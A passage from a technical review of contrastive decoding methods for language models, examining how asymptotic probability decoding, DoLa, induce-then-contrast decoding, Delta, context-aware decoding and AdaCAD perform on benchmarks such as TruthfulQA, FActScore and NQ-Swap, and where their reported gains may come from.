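If the problem comes from extrapolating linearly from two models, one remedy is to fit a better curve to more models. Chang and colleagues do this with asymptotic probability decoding, which estimates the probability each token would have in an infinitely large model of the same family. It works on probabilities instead of logits, so a rise from 0.005 to 0.15 counts as a modest change rather than a thirtyfold one.

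The preparation happens once, before anyone uses the method:

1. Run every available model in the family on some training text. For Pythia, this means seven models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and a million lines of Wikipedia. At each position, record the probabilities of the expert's 20 most likely tokens and a few less likely ones.
2. Make a copy of the amateur and subtract its logits from the expert's, as in ordinary contrastive decoding with T = 1. Treat the resulting probability of each token as a guess at its value in an infinitely large model.
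3. Give that guess and the recorded probabilities to a small neural network, which draws a curve through them. The curve has the form P + a·exp(−b(s − d)), where s is the logarithm of model size, P is the guess, and the network chooses a, b and d. It flattens out at P as s grows. For a token whose probability rises with size, the method first replaces every probability p with 1 − p, so that the curve always falls.
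4. Measure how far the curve lies from the recorded probabilities. If no curve that ends at P can fit them, the guess was bad, so adjust the copied amateur (and the network) to reduce the error. Two further penalties keep the curve from running too high at the expert's size, and keep the copy close to the original amateur.

After this training, the network and the intermediate models are no longer needed. The adjusted amateur replaces the original, so generating text takes no more computation than ordinary contrastive decoding.

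The most informative comparison comes from QASC, whose questions require combining two facts. Chang and colleagues tested these questions with and without the facts in the prompt. They measured perplexity, the inverse of the typical probability a model gives to the correct answer, so lower is better. A perplexity of 5 corresponds to a probability of about a fifth.

| Method | Facts in the prompt | Question alone |
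|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.702 | 8.127 |
| Contrastive decoding | 5.693 | 7.741 |
| Asymptotic probability decoding | 5.020 | 7.766 |
| Pythia 12B | 4.783 | 7.612 |

With the question alone, the two decoding methods perform equally well. Adding the facts makes the questions easier, but contrastive decoding then barely improves on the plain model, while the new method closes about three quarters of the gap to Pythia 12B. This is the result we would expect from obvious blindness, because a tiny amateur can often find the answer in the supplied facts. O'Brien and Lewis found that the contrast made LLaMA copy less from the question when it solved maths problems. This may help with a calculation, but it is a drawback when the answer is in the prompt.

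For Pythia, then, contrastive decoding at its best setting matched or beat the plain model in both columns, so obvious blindness limited the gain but did not cause a net loss. In the other two model families, contrastive decoding did slightly worse than the plain model when the facts were in the prompt, raising perplexity from 4.994 to 5.039 for OPT 6.7B and from 3.618 to 3.648 for Qwen1.5 4B. These losses are tiny, but Chang and colleagues had picked the best of 19 values of T on the same questions that they reported. A user who has to choose a setting in advance would probably do worse.

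Perplexity also needs careful interpretation because their score has no 1 + λ factor, so a stronger subtraction also shrinks all the logits and flattens the distribution. At λ = 1, this is equivalent to sampling from the weighted form at a temperature of two. Flattening can lower an overconfident model's perplexity without changing which answer it prefers, and the plain models in the comparison had no such adjustment. On CommonsenseQA, contrastive decoding cut Pythia's perplexity from 8.380 to 6.176, well below Pythia 12B's 8.140, but accuracy rose only from 65.8% to 67.1%. The comparison between the two decoding methods is fairer because both used the same form of score and their own best T.

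The accuracy differences on QASC are also small. With the facts supplied, the plain model got 85.6%, contrastive decoding 86.2% and the new method 87.4%. For open-ended writing, Chang and colleagues measured the share of named people, places and other entities that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia pages. For OPT, at one common sampling setting, this share fell from 38.2% with contrastive decoding to 34.1% with their method. But the share of severely repetitive continuations rose from 0.8% to 3.4%.

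It isn't entirely clear that the better curve causes the improvement. When Chang and colleagues skipped training the amateur and fitted the curves during generation, perplexity on QASC with facts was 5.725, slightly worse than the plain model's. They attribute this to noise in the individual probabilities, which training on many examples would average out. The method also needs a family with several small models, preferably some below a billion parameters, and they did not test it on instruction-tuned models.

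### What happened on newer models

Most people use instruction-tuned models, and there the gains shrink. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*, compared 14 decoding methods on Llama 2, including contrastive decoding with a weaker amateur. Their GSM8K scores show the difference between the base models and the chat versions:

| Expert | Base, greedy | Base, contrast | Chat, greedy | Chat, contrast |
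|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 13.87 | 17.21 | 24.79 | 26.46 |
| 13B | 28.81 | 33.36 | 34.57 | 36.62 |
| 70B | 57.39 | 63.91 | 51.93 | 52.24 |

The largest base model gained 6.5 points, and its chat version gained 0.3. Shi and colleagues suggest that decoding methods affect chat models less because these models concentrate their probability on fewer tokens. Entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability, was 1.05 for the 7B base model on GSM8K and 0.27 for the chat version.

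Even these gains depend on choosing the strength separately for each test. With one setting for all tasks, contrastive decoding lost 9.42% of its normalised score on the 7B base model and 3.35% on the chat model. A chatbot operator can't know whether the next question will be about maths or trivia, so a single setting is closer to real use.

Shi and colleagues also tested factuality directly, using FActScore, which breaks a text into claims and counts how many are correct. Contrastive decoding raised the 7B chat model's score from 44.74 to 46.11. Beam search, which looks for more probable text and needs no amateur, reached 47.80, so it is hard to attribute contrastive decoding's small improvement to removing an amateur's errors.

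The choice of amateur still matters after fine-tuning. *Enhancing Learned Knowledge in LoRA Adapters Through Efficient Contrastive Decoding* (2025) reports GSM8K results for a Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned on the task. Subtracting a small model, TinyLlama 1.1B, raised accuracy from 27.06% to 28.43%. The paper's own method, which uses a 7B Llama 2 model as the amateur, reached 33.06%. The amateur evidently does not need to be much smaller than the expert if the two differ in some other useful way, such as in what they learned from fine-tuning.

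On a somewhat newer model, contrastive decoding did not increase the number of answers that were both truthful and informative. Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Another language model judged whether each answer was truthful and whether it was informative. Of 100 answers, 59 were both under greedy decoding and 57 were both with a contrast strength of 0.5, a difference too small to mean much. Truthful answers rose from 66 to 93, while informative ones fell from 69 to 61.

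As Sun raised the strength of the subtraction from 0.1 to 2.0, the share of informative answers fell from 76% to 42%, while the share of truthful ones stayed between 84% and 93% with no trend. The share of answers that were both fell from 66% to 40%. Sun concludes that the contrast made the model more cautious without making it more accurate. Most settings were tested on only 50 questions, and the results depend on the judge. When GPT-6 Astra marked greedy answers to the full set of 817 questions, it passed 39.4% of them, against 61.1% for the original judge. Sun did not have the contrastive answers marked again. Still, the fall from 66% to 40% is large, and the truthfulness score alone does not show it.

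The extra model also adds relatively more overhead than it once did. O'Brien and Lewis estimated that their 1.5B amateur added about 3% to the computation of the 65B expert. Liu and colleagues timed an 8B Llama 3 model with a 1B amateur and found that the expert took about 7 milliseconds per step and the amateur added almost 4. They were trying to make contrastive decoding faster, so they measured accuracy mainly to confirm that the faster version matched the slower one.

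Some researchers therefore use the comparison to train models instead of to generate answers. *LightReasoner* (2025) uses the disagreement between an expert and an amateur to train the expert, partly because contrastive decoding needs both models at every step and a large gap in ability between them. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) uses the subtraction to write training examples. The expert is an instruction-tuned model and the amateur is the same model before that tuning, so the contrast emphasises the ability to follow instructions over what both versions already know. Losing some factual knowledge may matter less in such a training set than in an answer to a user.

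Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking by Subtraction*, use a different design for reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. They subtract a second prediction made by the same model, rather than a weaker model's, and only where the model is uncertain. They report gains on competition maths with Qwen3 models and a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

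## Does subtracting earlier layers or a deliberately less truthful model make answers truer?

A small amateur model differs from the expert in much more than truthfulness, so subtracting it removes good predictions along with bad ones. To get a more useful distribution to subtract, researchers have tried taking one from the early layers of the same model or training a second model to fabricate.

### Reading a prediction from the middle of the model

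Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer revises a long list of numbers, and an output head turns the last layer's numbers into logits. Applying the head to an earlier layer's numbers gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped there.

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, subtracted this early prediction from the final one. DoLa, short for decoding by contrasting layers, repeats the following steps at each token:

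1. Compute the final next-token distribution p+ and, from the same run of the model, the early distributions at every second layer within a chosen range.
2. Measure how far each early distribution q is from the final one, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence: ½ Σ p+ log(p+/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m), where m is the average of p+ and q. It is zero if the two are identical.
3. Take the layer with the largest divergence as the reference distribution p−.
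4. Score each token by log p+ − log p−.
5. Discard every token that fails the plausibility mask, with μ at 0.1, and choose from the rest.

The fourth step uses the original log-ratio, not the weighted form.

Chuang and colleagues illustrate the idea with the capital of Washington state. "Seattle", the wrong answer, has a high probability at every layer, perhaps because any well-known city in the state fits the sentence. "Olympia", the right answer, becomes probable only in the later layers. As an invented example, suppose Seattle stays at 0.45 while Olympia climbs from 0.05 to 0.35. Dividing each word's final probability by its earlier one gives 1 for Seattle and 7 for Olympia, so Olympia scores higher.

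DoLa needs no second model and slowed LLaMA by only 1% to 8%. But it sometimes made the model repeat whole sentences, especially in long chains of reasoning, so Chuang and colleagues added a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared.

### Does a late rise mean a true answer?

DoLa assumes that factual knowledge enters the prediction in the later layers. To test this, Chuang and colleagues ran LLaMA-7B on news text and recorded which earlier layer's prediction differed most from the final layer's. It was one of layers 22 to 30 for 58% of tokens in names, but for 22% of other tokens, where it was usually the first layer. Predictions for names do seem to settle in later layers than predictions for ordinary words.

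The name the model settles on may still be wrong. Huang notes that growth in a word's probability across layers can also reflect "an increasingly confident mistake". If an early layer gives Sydney 0.30 and Canberra 0.20 as the capital of Australia, and the final layer gives them 0.60 and 0.25, Sydney has grown by a larger factor, so DoLa makes the error worse. The news text experiment measured when predictions changed, but not whether they improved.

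Another objection to methods like DoLa is that they assume the final layer is the most reliable. Das, Jin and colleagues (2024), who raise it in *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models*, extend the trend in the probabilities beyond the final layer and choose the early layer by how widely it spreads its probability. He, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *DeLTa*, fit a straight line to the logits across layers, much as the forecast in the previous section did across model sizes. They report gains of up to 4.9% on TruthfulQA and 7.3% on GSM8K. Both methods still assume that the trend across layers leads towards the truth.

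*Decoding Uncertainty* (2025) describes self-logits evolution decoding (SLED) as comparing the final logits with earlier ones to estimate what knowledge in the model is underexpressed in its output, then moving the final logits a small step in that direction. The user has to choose the step size and the number of top tokens to compare. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) reports that SLED's code needed an upgrade to run on newer models, and that each model needed its own search for good settings. In one of that paper's examples, both SLED and greedy decoding produced the wrong answer that the comedian Josh Blue, who has a disability, could not take part in the Paralympics.

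It is also unclear how much the choice of layer matters. Chuang and colleagues tried a version of DoLa that always subtracts the same layer, chosen using validation questions. It beat the full method in most of their TruthfulQA and FACTOR comparisons but did worse on reasoning tasks. Choosing layers at random usually gave worse results than not using DoLa.

Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, replaced DoLa's rule for choosing a layer with rules based on attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens. One rule picks the layer that spreads its attention most widely, and another does the opposite, picking the layer that concentrates it most. On LLaMA-65B they scored 59.7 and 59.2 on one TruthfulQA measure, against 58.7 for DoLa and 46.5 for ordinary decoding. They tied on Mistral-7B,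 but on LLaMA-7B the second rule won clearly, by 62.8 to 55.4. If opposite rules give nearly the same gain, the gain may have little to do with finding the layer where a fact appears, so it is worth checking how the test computes its scores.

### How TruthfulQA scores an answer

In the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the model doesn't choose an option or write anything. The evaluator feeds it each listed answer, adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, and compares the totals. Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *DHI*, define the three usual measures as follows:

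- **MC1** is 1 if the best true answer outscores every false answer, and 0 otherwise.
- **MC2** is the share of probability that falls on the true answers, Σ_true exp(s) / (Σ_true exp(s) + Σ_false exp(s)), where s is an answer's total score.
- **MC3** is the fraction of true answers that outscore every false one.

Suppose the best true answer has a total of −10, a second true answer −14 and a false answer −12. Then MC1 is 1, MC2 is 0.88 and MC3 is 0.5. The benchmark averages each measure over all questions and reports the average as a percentage.

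Here are DoLa's main results from 2023, with ordinary decoding first in each cell. FACTOR tests whether a model can identify the correct continuation of a passage from four options, and StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning.

| LLaMA model | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 | FACTOR (Wikipedia) | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 25.6 → 32.2 | 40.6 → 63.8 | 19.2 → 32.1 | 58.6 → 62.2 | 60.1 → 64.1 | 10.8 → 10.5 |
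| 13B | 28.3 → 28.9 | 43.3 → 64.9 | 20.8 → 34.8 | 62.6 → 66.2 | 66.6 → 67.6 | 16.7 → 18.0 |
| 33B | 31.7 → 30.5 | 49.5 → 62.3 | 24.2 → 34.0 | 69.5 → 70.3 | 69.9 → 72.1 | 33.8 → 35.5 |
| 65B | 30.8 → 31.1 | 46.9 → 64.6 | 22.7 → 34.3 | 72.2 → 72.4 | 70.5 → 72.9 | 51.2 → 54.0 |

On TruthfulQA, MC2 rose by 13 to 23 points, while MC1 barely changed except on the smallest model. Gains on other benchmarks were four points or less.

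The plausibility mask can change these scores a great deal. When a model writes freely, the mask only keeps it from choosing an improbable token. In a multiple-choice test the wording is fixed, and a listed answer may contain a token that the mask removes. That token's score, and therefore the whole answer's, would be minus infinity. Chuang and colleagues used −1,000 instead, to avoid "ruining" the likelihood scores, but the answer still ranks below any answer without a masked token.

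In the example above, one masked token in the best true answer lowers MC1 from 1 to 0, MC2 from 0.88 to 0.12 and MC3 from 0.5 to 0, if the other scores stay the same. One masked token in the false answer raises MC2 and MC3 to 1. An unusual phrase is enough to trigger the mask, and a long answer has more chances to contain one. Although the mask alone has no effect under greedy decoding, it can change these scores, so a fair test needs a run with the mask and no subtraction.

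Chuang and colleagues found that DoLa did better on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions without softmax, the step that turns its contrastive scores back into probabilities, and they skipped softmax for that test only. On LLaMA-7B, MC2 was 40.6 with ordinary decoding, 52.2 with DoLa using softmax and 63.8 with DoLa without it, so half of the reported gain came from skipping softmax. That half can't carry over to greedy decoding, because softmax never changes which token scores highest.

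MC2 also depends on the scale of the scores. If a question has one false answer scored −10 and one true answer scored −12, its MC2 is 0.12. Dividing both scores by four raises MC2 to 0.38, even though the false answer still scores higher. MC1 and MC3 depend only on the order of the answers, so the change in scale can't explain the rise in MC3, but the mask might.

Sakai and colleagues reran DoLa and got a smaller gain on LLaMA-7B, reaching an MC2 of 56.5, compared with 63.8 in the original, from nearly the same baseline. They also found gains on Gemma-7B (47.5 to 57.7) and Mistral-7B (48.0 to 56.3). Their paper came out in July 2026, but its models date from 2023 and early 2024, and it doesn't test models on answers they write themselves.

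The same method can raise one multiple-choice score and lower another. Guo and colleagues report that DoLa raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's MC2 score from 54.6 to 60.8 but lowered its MC1 score from 37.6 to 33.0.

### When the model writes its own answers

Chuang and colleagues tested open-ended answers to the TruthfulQA questions, with a fine-tuned GPT-3 as the judge. DoLa raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative by 12 to 17 percentage points. Asked when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed, LLaMA-33B answered 4 July 1776 under greedy decoding and the correct date, 2 August, with DoLa.

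Part of this gain came from fewer refusals. LLaMA-33B replied "I have no comment" to 38% of the questions without DoLa and to 8% with it. The share of truthful answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, because the judge normally counts a refusal as truthful. For example, the model had declined to comment on the effects of red shoes, but with DoLa it claimed that they make it harder to hide. Dividing the share of answers that were both truthful and informative by the share of questions answered gives a rise only from about 51% to 53%. The same rough calculation for LLaMA-65B gives a rise from 43% to 52%, so fewer refusals don't explain all of the gain.

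The results for chat models are much worse. Shi and colleagues included DoLa in their comparison of decoding methods on Llama 2:

| Test (Llama-2-7B-Chat) | Greedy | DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore, share of correct claims | 44.74 | 36.37 |
| AlpacaEval, win rate against an older model | 76.40 | 55.40 |
| XSUM, overlap with reference summaries | 16.42 | 8.84 |
| GSM8K | 24.79 | 22.14 |
| CommonsenseQA | 50.61 | 52.74 |

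DoLa had the lowest score of all 14 methods on the first four tests. Shi and colleagues found that the model often failed to stop. DoLa may have wrongly penalized the token that ends an answer, since early layers may already predict it. The larger chat models also lost accuracy on GSM8K, by 1.4 points at 13B and 3.1 at 70B. The base models did better, with the 70B score rising from 57.39 to 61.33, but DoLa lowered the 7B base model's scores on all four translation tests.

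This comparison may be a little harsh. Shi and colleagues say they did not study combinations of decoding methods with a repetition penalty, so DoLa probably ran without the one its inventors recommend. But Guo and colleagues also found a loss on FActScore, from 63.8 to 61.3 on the same chat model. (Their scores are higher throughout, so the two sets can't be compared directly.)

DoLa doesn't suit very small models, either. On GPT-2 Medium, which has 335 million parameters, it cut accuracy on FACTOR's news questions from 41.0% to 22.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Chuang and colleagues suggest that a small model knows too little for its layers to differ in a useful way.

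Transformers, a popular open-source library for running language models, removed DoLa in version 4.56, released in 2025. Users now have to load the code from a separate community repository kept by Hugging Face, the company behind the library.

### Training a model to fabricate

Early layers are a by-product of the model's design, and nobody chose them for their errors. Induce-then-contrast decoding, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2023, trains the errors in on purpose. (It shares the abbreviation ICD with instruction contrastive decoding, a method for models that read images.) It has two steps:

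1. Fine-tune a model on false answers, so that it fabricates fluently. For TruthfulQA, this means 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from HaluEval, a collection of hallucinated text. For biographies, it means 3,500 biographies into which ChatGPT has inserted false information.
2. Subtract this negative model's prediction from the main model's at every token, usually with a plausibility mask.

Two later methods try to make the fabrications more varied. Sheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized Contrastive Decoding with Hard Negative Samples for LLM Hallucination Mitigation*, train the negative model on the HaluEval text both as it stands and with small changes to the numbers that represent each word. They choose these changes to make each training example as hard as possible, so that the model learns more than the surface patterns of the data.

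Diverse hallucination induction, or DHI, starts from correct answers instead of false ones. Guo and colleagues mark the tokens that state the fact and discourage the negative model from producing them, without specifying replacements. They also keep later tokens from attending to the marked ones during training, so the rest of the sentence stays coherent.

All three methods use Llama-2-7B-Chat as the main model and a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B base model as the negative one. The table combines results from both papers. FActScore evaluates biographies that the model writes, while TriviaQA and Natural Questions test short factual answers.

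| Test | Greedy | Induce-then-contrast | Regularized | DHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA MC1 | 37.6 | 40.5 or 46.3 | 50.1 | 41.9 |
| TruthfulQA MC2 | 54.6 | 69.7 or 69.1 | 74.4 | 72.6 |
| FActScore | 63.8 | 66.3 | – | 68.1 |
| TriviaQA, exact match | 46.5 | 50.9 | 51.2 | – |
| Natural Questions, exact match | 23.5 | 26.2 | 26.6 | – |

In cells with two numbers, the first is from Guo and colleagues and the second is from Sheng and colleagues. Their MC1 results may differ partly because Sheng and colleagues trained the negative model on four different selections of HaluEval and reported the best result for each benchmark.

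Unlike DoLa on the same model, induce-then-contrast decoding also improved written answers, though by less than it improved MC2. It added 2.5 points on FActScore and about 4 on TriviaQA. Sheng and colleagues also report that their method preserved the model's performance on MMLU and on the hard part of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge.

They also tested free-form answers on TruthfulQA, and 47.7% were truthful and informative with their method, compared with 41.2% with induce-then-contrast decoding. They gave no result for greedy decoding, so we can't tell whether either method helped. With each method, about 23% of the answers were refusals, and Sheng and colleagues warn that their judge often counts refusals as fully correct.

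The fabrication also probably doesn't account for most of the gain. Guo and colleagues varied how strongly they discouraged the negative model from producing correct tokens, and averaged the MC1, MC2 and MC3 scores. Greedy decoding averaged 40.1, and DHI averaged 53.2 at its best setting. With the strength at zero, where nothing pushes the negative model away from the facts, DHI still averaged 49.8, so about three quarters of the gain remained without any induced hallucination.

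The likely explanation is that the two models differ in more than honesty, because the main model has had chat training and the negative model has not. On the same average, the plain base model scored 30.9 and the chat model 40.1, so chat training already makes a large difference, and subtracting a base model would exaggerate it. The way the test scores fixed answers may add to this. Subtracting the plain base model as a control would show how much the training on falsehoods adds.

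The description of DHI is also inconsistent. According to the text, training penalises the correct tokens, but the printed formula gives them a small positive weight. With that weight, the negative model would still learn the right answers, only more slowly. The formula may contain a misprint.

### When the negative model can't write properly

Training a model to fabricate can also damage its grammar, which is the risk Huang warned about. Sheng and colleagues use the year of the Boxing Day tsunami as an example, and some invented probabilities show the problem:

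| Year | Main model | Fluent fabricator | Ratio | Incoherent model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.010 | 45 |
| 2004 (correct) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.012 | 33 |

The model that produces fluent falsehoods gives the wrong year a higher probability than the correct one, so subtracting it ranks the correct year, 2004, first. The incoherent model no longer predicts a year at all, so both years get a high ratio just because they fit the sentence. Their order then depends on the main model's own error and on noise.

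Two experiments fit this account and indicate that a badly damaged negative model can be worse than none. When Guo and colleagues raised the strength of their training from 0.05 to 0.20, the TruthfulQA average fell from 53.2 to 50.4, which they attribute to implausible and incoherent output from the negative model. When Sheng and colleagues replaced their carefully chosen changes to the word representations with random ones, accuracy on FACTOR's Wikipedia questions dropped to 38.9%, compared with 57.0% for greedy decoding.

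Other methods avoid the training by temporarily damaging the model while it runs. In *LayerCake*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) block attention to certain tokens at certain depths. They found that Llama-2-7B attends mostly to punctuation and the start-of-text marker in its first five layers, and more to meaningful words in layers 5 to 16. When asked for the most popular sport in Japan, the model normally answers "Baseball", but blocking attention to punctuation in the early layers and to meaningful words in the middle ones changes its answer to "Sumo". LayerCake subtracts this disrupted prediction from the normal one.

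Wu and colleagues leave the meaningful words alone in the early layers so that the errors stay relevant to the question. But they measured each block's effect by the drop in accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday sentence completion, which reflects a loss of general ability as much as a loss of truthfulness. *HICD* (2025) instead scatters the attention of selected parts of the model, and another method switches off the parts that retrieve earlier text. With all of these methods, it is difficult to remove knowledge without also removing fluency.

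### Hiding part of the question

*Delta* (Huang and Chen, 2025) leaves the model unchanged and alters its input. It replaces a random 70% of the input tokens with a filler token and subtracts the resulting prediction, with λ at 0.3 and μ at 0.1. In the paper's example, a prompt mentions a mouldy banana and asks for its colour. If the filler token replaces "mouldy", the model predicts "yellow", and subtracting that prediction favours "brown".

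Huang and Chen tested Delta on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a 2024 model. On SQuAD, where the answer is in a supplied passage, exact matches rose from 58.8% to 61.8% under greedy decoding. On the second version of SQuAD, which adds questions that the passage can't answer, they rose from 41.3% to 47.8%. All of that second gain came from the unanswerable questions, where the model correctly gave no answer 38.2% of the time instead of 23.6%. On the answerable ones, accuracy fell from 59.1% to 57.5%. Delta seems to have made the model more likely to abstain, which helps only if enough of the questions have no answer.

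Huang and Chen also report a gain of almost 8 points on TriviaQA, but only when the model sampled its answers:

| TriviaQA, exact match | Without Delta | With Delta |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 48.3 | 48.1 |
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 35.4 | 43.2 |

The plausibility mask alone can improve sampled answers. Huang and Chen did not test it separately, so it may account for much of the gain. Greedy decoding without Delta was better than sampling with it. On Natural Questions, Delta also caused a small loss under greedy decoding and a gain under sampling. On CommonsenseQA and MMLU, whose questions come without a passage, Delta made little or no difference.

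## What happens when a model's prior belief is subtracted to favour a supplied text?

A language model can ignore a passage in its prompt that contradicts what it learned in training. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, gave LLaMA a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2022, and asked how many World Cups Argentina had won. The model answered "Two", partly because its training data were out of date.

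Their remedy, context-aware decoding, resembles Delta but hides the whole passage instead of random words. At each token the model makes one prediction with the passage and one without it, and the score amplifies the difference:

(1 + λ) log p(w | passage, question) − λ log p(w | question)

This method is the weighted form of contrastive decoding. The preferred distribution comes from the full prompt, and the reference distribution, which represents the model's prior belief, comes from the question alone. The method's original version has no plausibility mask.

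Suppose the model gives "Two" a probability of 0.55 and "Three" 0.40 with the document, and 0.95 and 0.02 without it. Greedy decoding with the document picks "Two". At λ = 1, the contrastive scores are 0.55²/0.95 = 0.32 for "Two" and 0.40²/0.02 = 8 for "Three", so contrastive decoding picks "Three", the answer in the document.

### The original results

Shi and colleagues tested the method on conflicts between a prompt and the model's memory. NQ-Swap uses questions people typed into Google, each with a Wikipedia passage in which another name replaces the answer. The replacement counts as correct. In MemoTrap, the model has to write a familiar saying with an unfamiliar ending, such as "Better late than early". The table gives the percentage of exact matches for greedy decoding, then for context-aware decoding with λ = 1.

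| Test | LLaMA 30B | FLAN-T5 11B |
|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap (altered passages) | 9.6 → 37.7 | 73.0 → 77.1 |
| MemoTrap | 25.8 → 50.6 | 82.0 → 88.7 |
| Natural Questions (original passages) | 23.8 → 34.0 | 85.5 → 82.5 |

LLaMA had no instruction tuning and often failed to answer from even an unaltered passage. FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned model from Google, had less room to improve and lost three points on the original passages. Shi and colleagues attribute this loss to its training on Natural Questions. If so, the problem is general, because the subtraction penalises any answer the model has already learned.

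In tests on news summaries with λ = 0.5, LLaMA 30B's score on FactKB, an automatic measure of factual consistency, rose from 76.8 to 87.8 for CNN and Daily Mail articles. On XSum, which asks for one-sentence summaries, it rose from 47.7 to 66.4.

The baseline for summaries was nucleus sampling, which may have exaggerated the method's benefit. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCAD*, found that greedy decoding produced better CNN and Daily Mail summaries than nucleus sampling. With greedy decoding, adding the contrast barely changed Llama 3 70B's score on AlignScore, another consistency measure (91.4 without, 91.0 with), but raised Mistral 7B's from 80.8 to 90.6. Llama 3 70B did improve on TofuEval, which asks for summaries of one topic in a meeting or interview, from 76.7 to 83.9. The contrast seems to help mainly when a model would otherwise neglect the document.

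### When memory and passage agree

Suppose λ is 1 and a passage about France names Paris as the capital and also mentions Lyon. The user asks for the capital, which the model can already give correctly without the passage.

| Token | With passage | Without passage | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Lyon | 0.15 | 0.01 | 15 | 2.25 |

Lyon scores highest, although both predictions ranked Paris first. A plausibility mask of μ = 0.1 doesn't remove Lyon, because it keeps every token with a probability of at least 0.08. This is the same "obvious blindness" as in the bees example. Even if the passage had raised the probability of Paris to 1, its ratio would have been only 1/0.95, or about 1.05.

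A smaller λ would have kept Paris as the top answer here, since Lyon overtakes it when λ reaches about 0.58. But a smaller λ also corrects fewer of the answers that need correcting.

Real models make the same kind of mistake. In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) asked a model who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, and supplied a passage that named Michael Gambon. The model answered correctly with and without the passage, but context-aware decoding changed its answer to Richard Harris, the actor who had died.

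Tao and Agrawal also measured how often this happens, using passages that restate the correct answer. Llama 3.1 8B answered 58.4% of the questions correctly without a passage and 77.6% with one, but only 60.4% when context-aware decoding was added. For the 70B model the figures were 41.7%, 69.7% and 42.8%. Context-aware decoding thus removed nearly all the benefit of supplying the passage. These scores require an exact match, so a correct answer in the wrong form counts as an error. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers instead, context-aware decoding lowered the 8B model's score by less, from 89.6% to 75.6%.

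Wang and colleagues found similar harm on ordinary question-answering tests. They ran four base models on NQ-Swap and five other tests, with λ = 1. On the other five, context-aware decoding scored an average of 18.6 points below greedy decoding. Llama 3 70B's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 90.2% to 54.6%. Sometimes the output didn't answer the question. When asked how many steps the CN Tower has, the model wrote about a man who had climbed its stairs in under eight minutes.

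With Llama 3 8B, accuracy stayed below greedy decoding on all five tests even when Wang and colleagues used separate validation questions to choose a λ of 0.25 or 0.5 for each test. The harm was much smaller on instruction-tuned models. With Llama 3 70B Instruct, accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 64.1% to 58.4%, but it did not fall by more than about one point on any of the other four tests.

### Letting the disagreement set the strength

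Wang and colleagues' AdaCAD replaces the fixed λ with a new value at every token. That value is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions with and without the passage, the same measure that DoLa uses to choose a layer. With base-2 logarithms, it can't exceed one. If the passage changes the predictions little, the correction is weak.

The table applies this rule to the two earlier examples and to a third, in which the model gives less weight to the World Cup document. I treat all the remaining tokens as a single token when calculating the divergence.

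| Question | With passage | Without passage | Answer at λ = 1 | AdaCAD's λ | AdaCAD's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | Paris 0.80, Lyon 0.15 | Paris 0.95, Lyon 0.01 | Lyon | 0.06 | Paris |
| World Cups | Two 0.55, Three 0.40 | Two 0.95, Three 0.02 | Three | 0.19 | Three |
| World Cups, document mostly ignored | Two 0.75, Three 0.22 | Two 0.95, Three 0.02 | Three | 0.08 | Two |

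AdaCAD restores Paris as the answer and corrects the first World Cup answer. It fails in the last row because a model that mostly ignores a passage makes similar predictions with and without it, so AdaCAD measures little conflict and applies little correction. The numbers in that row are also close to those for Paris and Lyon, so a rule based only on the probabilities can't easily distinguish a passage the model is ignoring from one that merely mentions another city.

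The results for Llama 3 70B show the same trade-off. Wang and colleagues built a set called NQ-Synth to test inputs without a conflict. They asked the model 500 questions, then edited each passage to contain the model's own answer.

| Decoding method | Conflict (NQ-Swap) | No conflict (NQ-Synth) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 51.6 | 88.2 |
| Context-aware, λ = 1 | 79.6 | 64.0 |
| AdaCAD | 62.8 | 86.4 |

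AdaCAD avoids most of the damage on passages that agree with the model's prior belief, but loses more than half of the gain on passages that conflict with it. The largest λ in each answer averaged 0.45 on the conflicting passages and 0.28 on the others, so the divergence separates the two groups, though not sharply.

Wang and colleagues report that AdaCAD gains an average of 2.4 points over greedy decoding across all four base models and six tests. Nearly all of that gain comes from NQ-Swap. On the other five tests together, AdaCAD beats greedy decoding by only about 0.2 points. It is much safer than using a fixed strength, but it makes almost no difference on ordinary questions.

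Other methods try to detect when to leave the answer unchanged. Tao and Agrawal's method uses the prediction made without the passage when that prediction is confident and the passage barely changes it. *Accept or Repair* (2026) first writes an ordinary answer, tests whether the passage supports it, and sends it to a contrastive decoder only if it is unsupported. Other methods apply a similar subtraction only where a summariser is uncertain, or mix in a prompt that asks the model to abstain.

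### Contrasting the passage and the instruction separately

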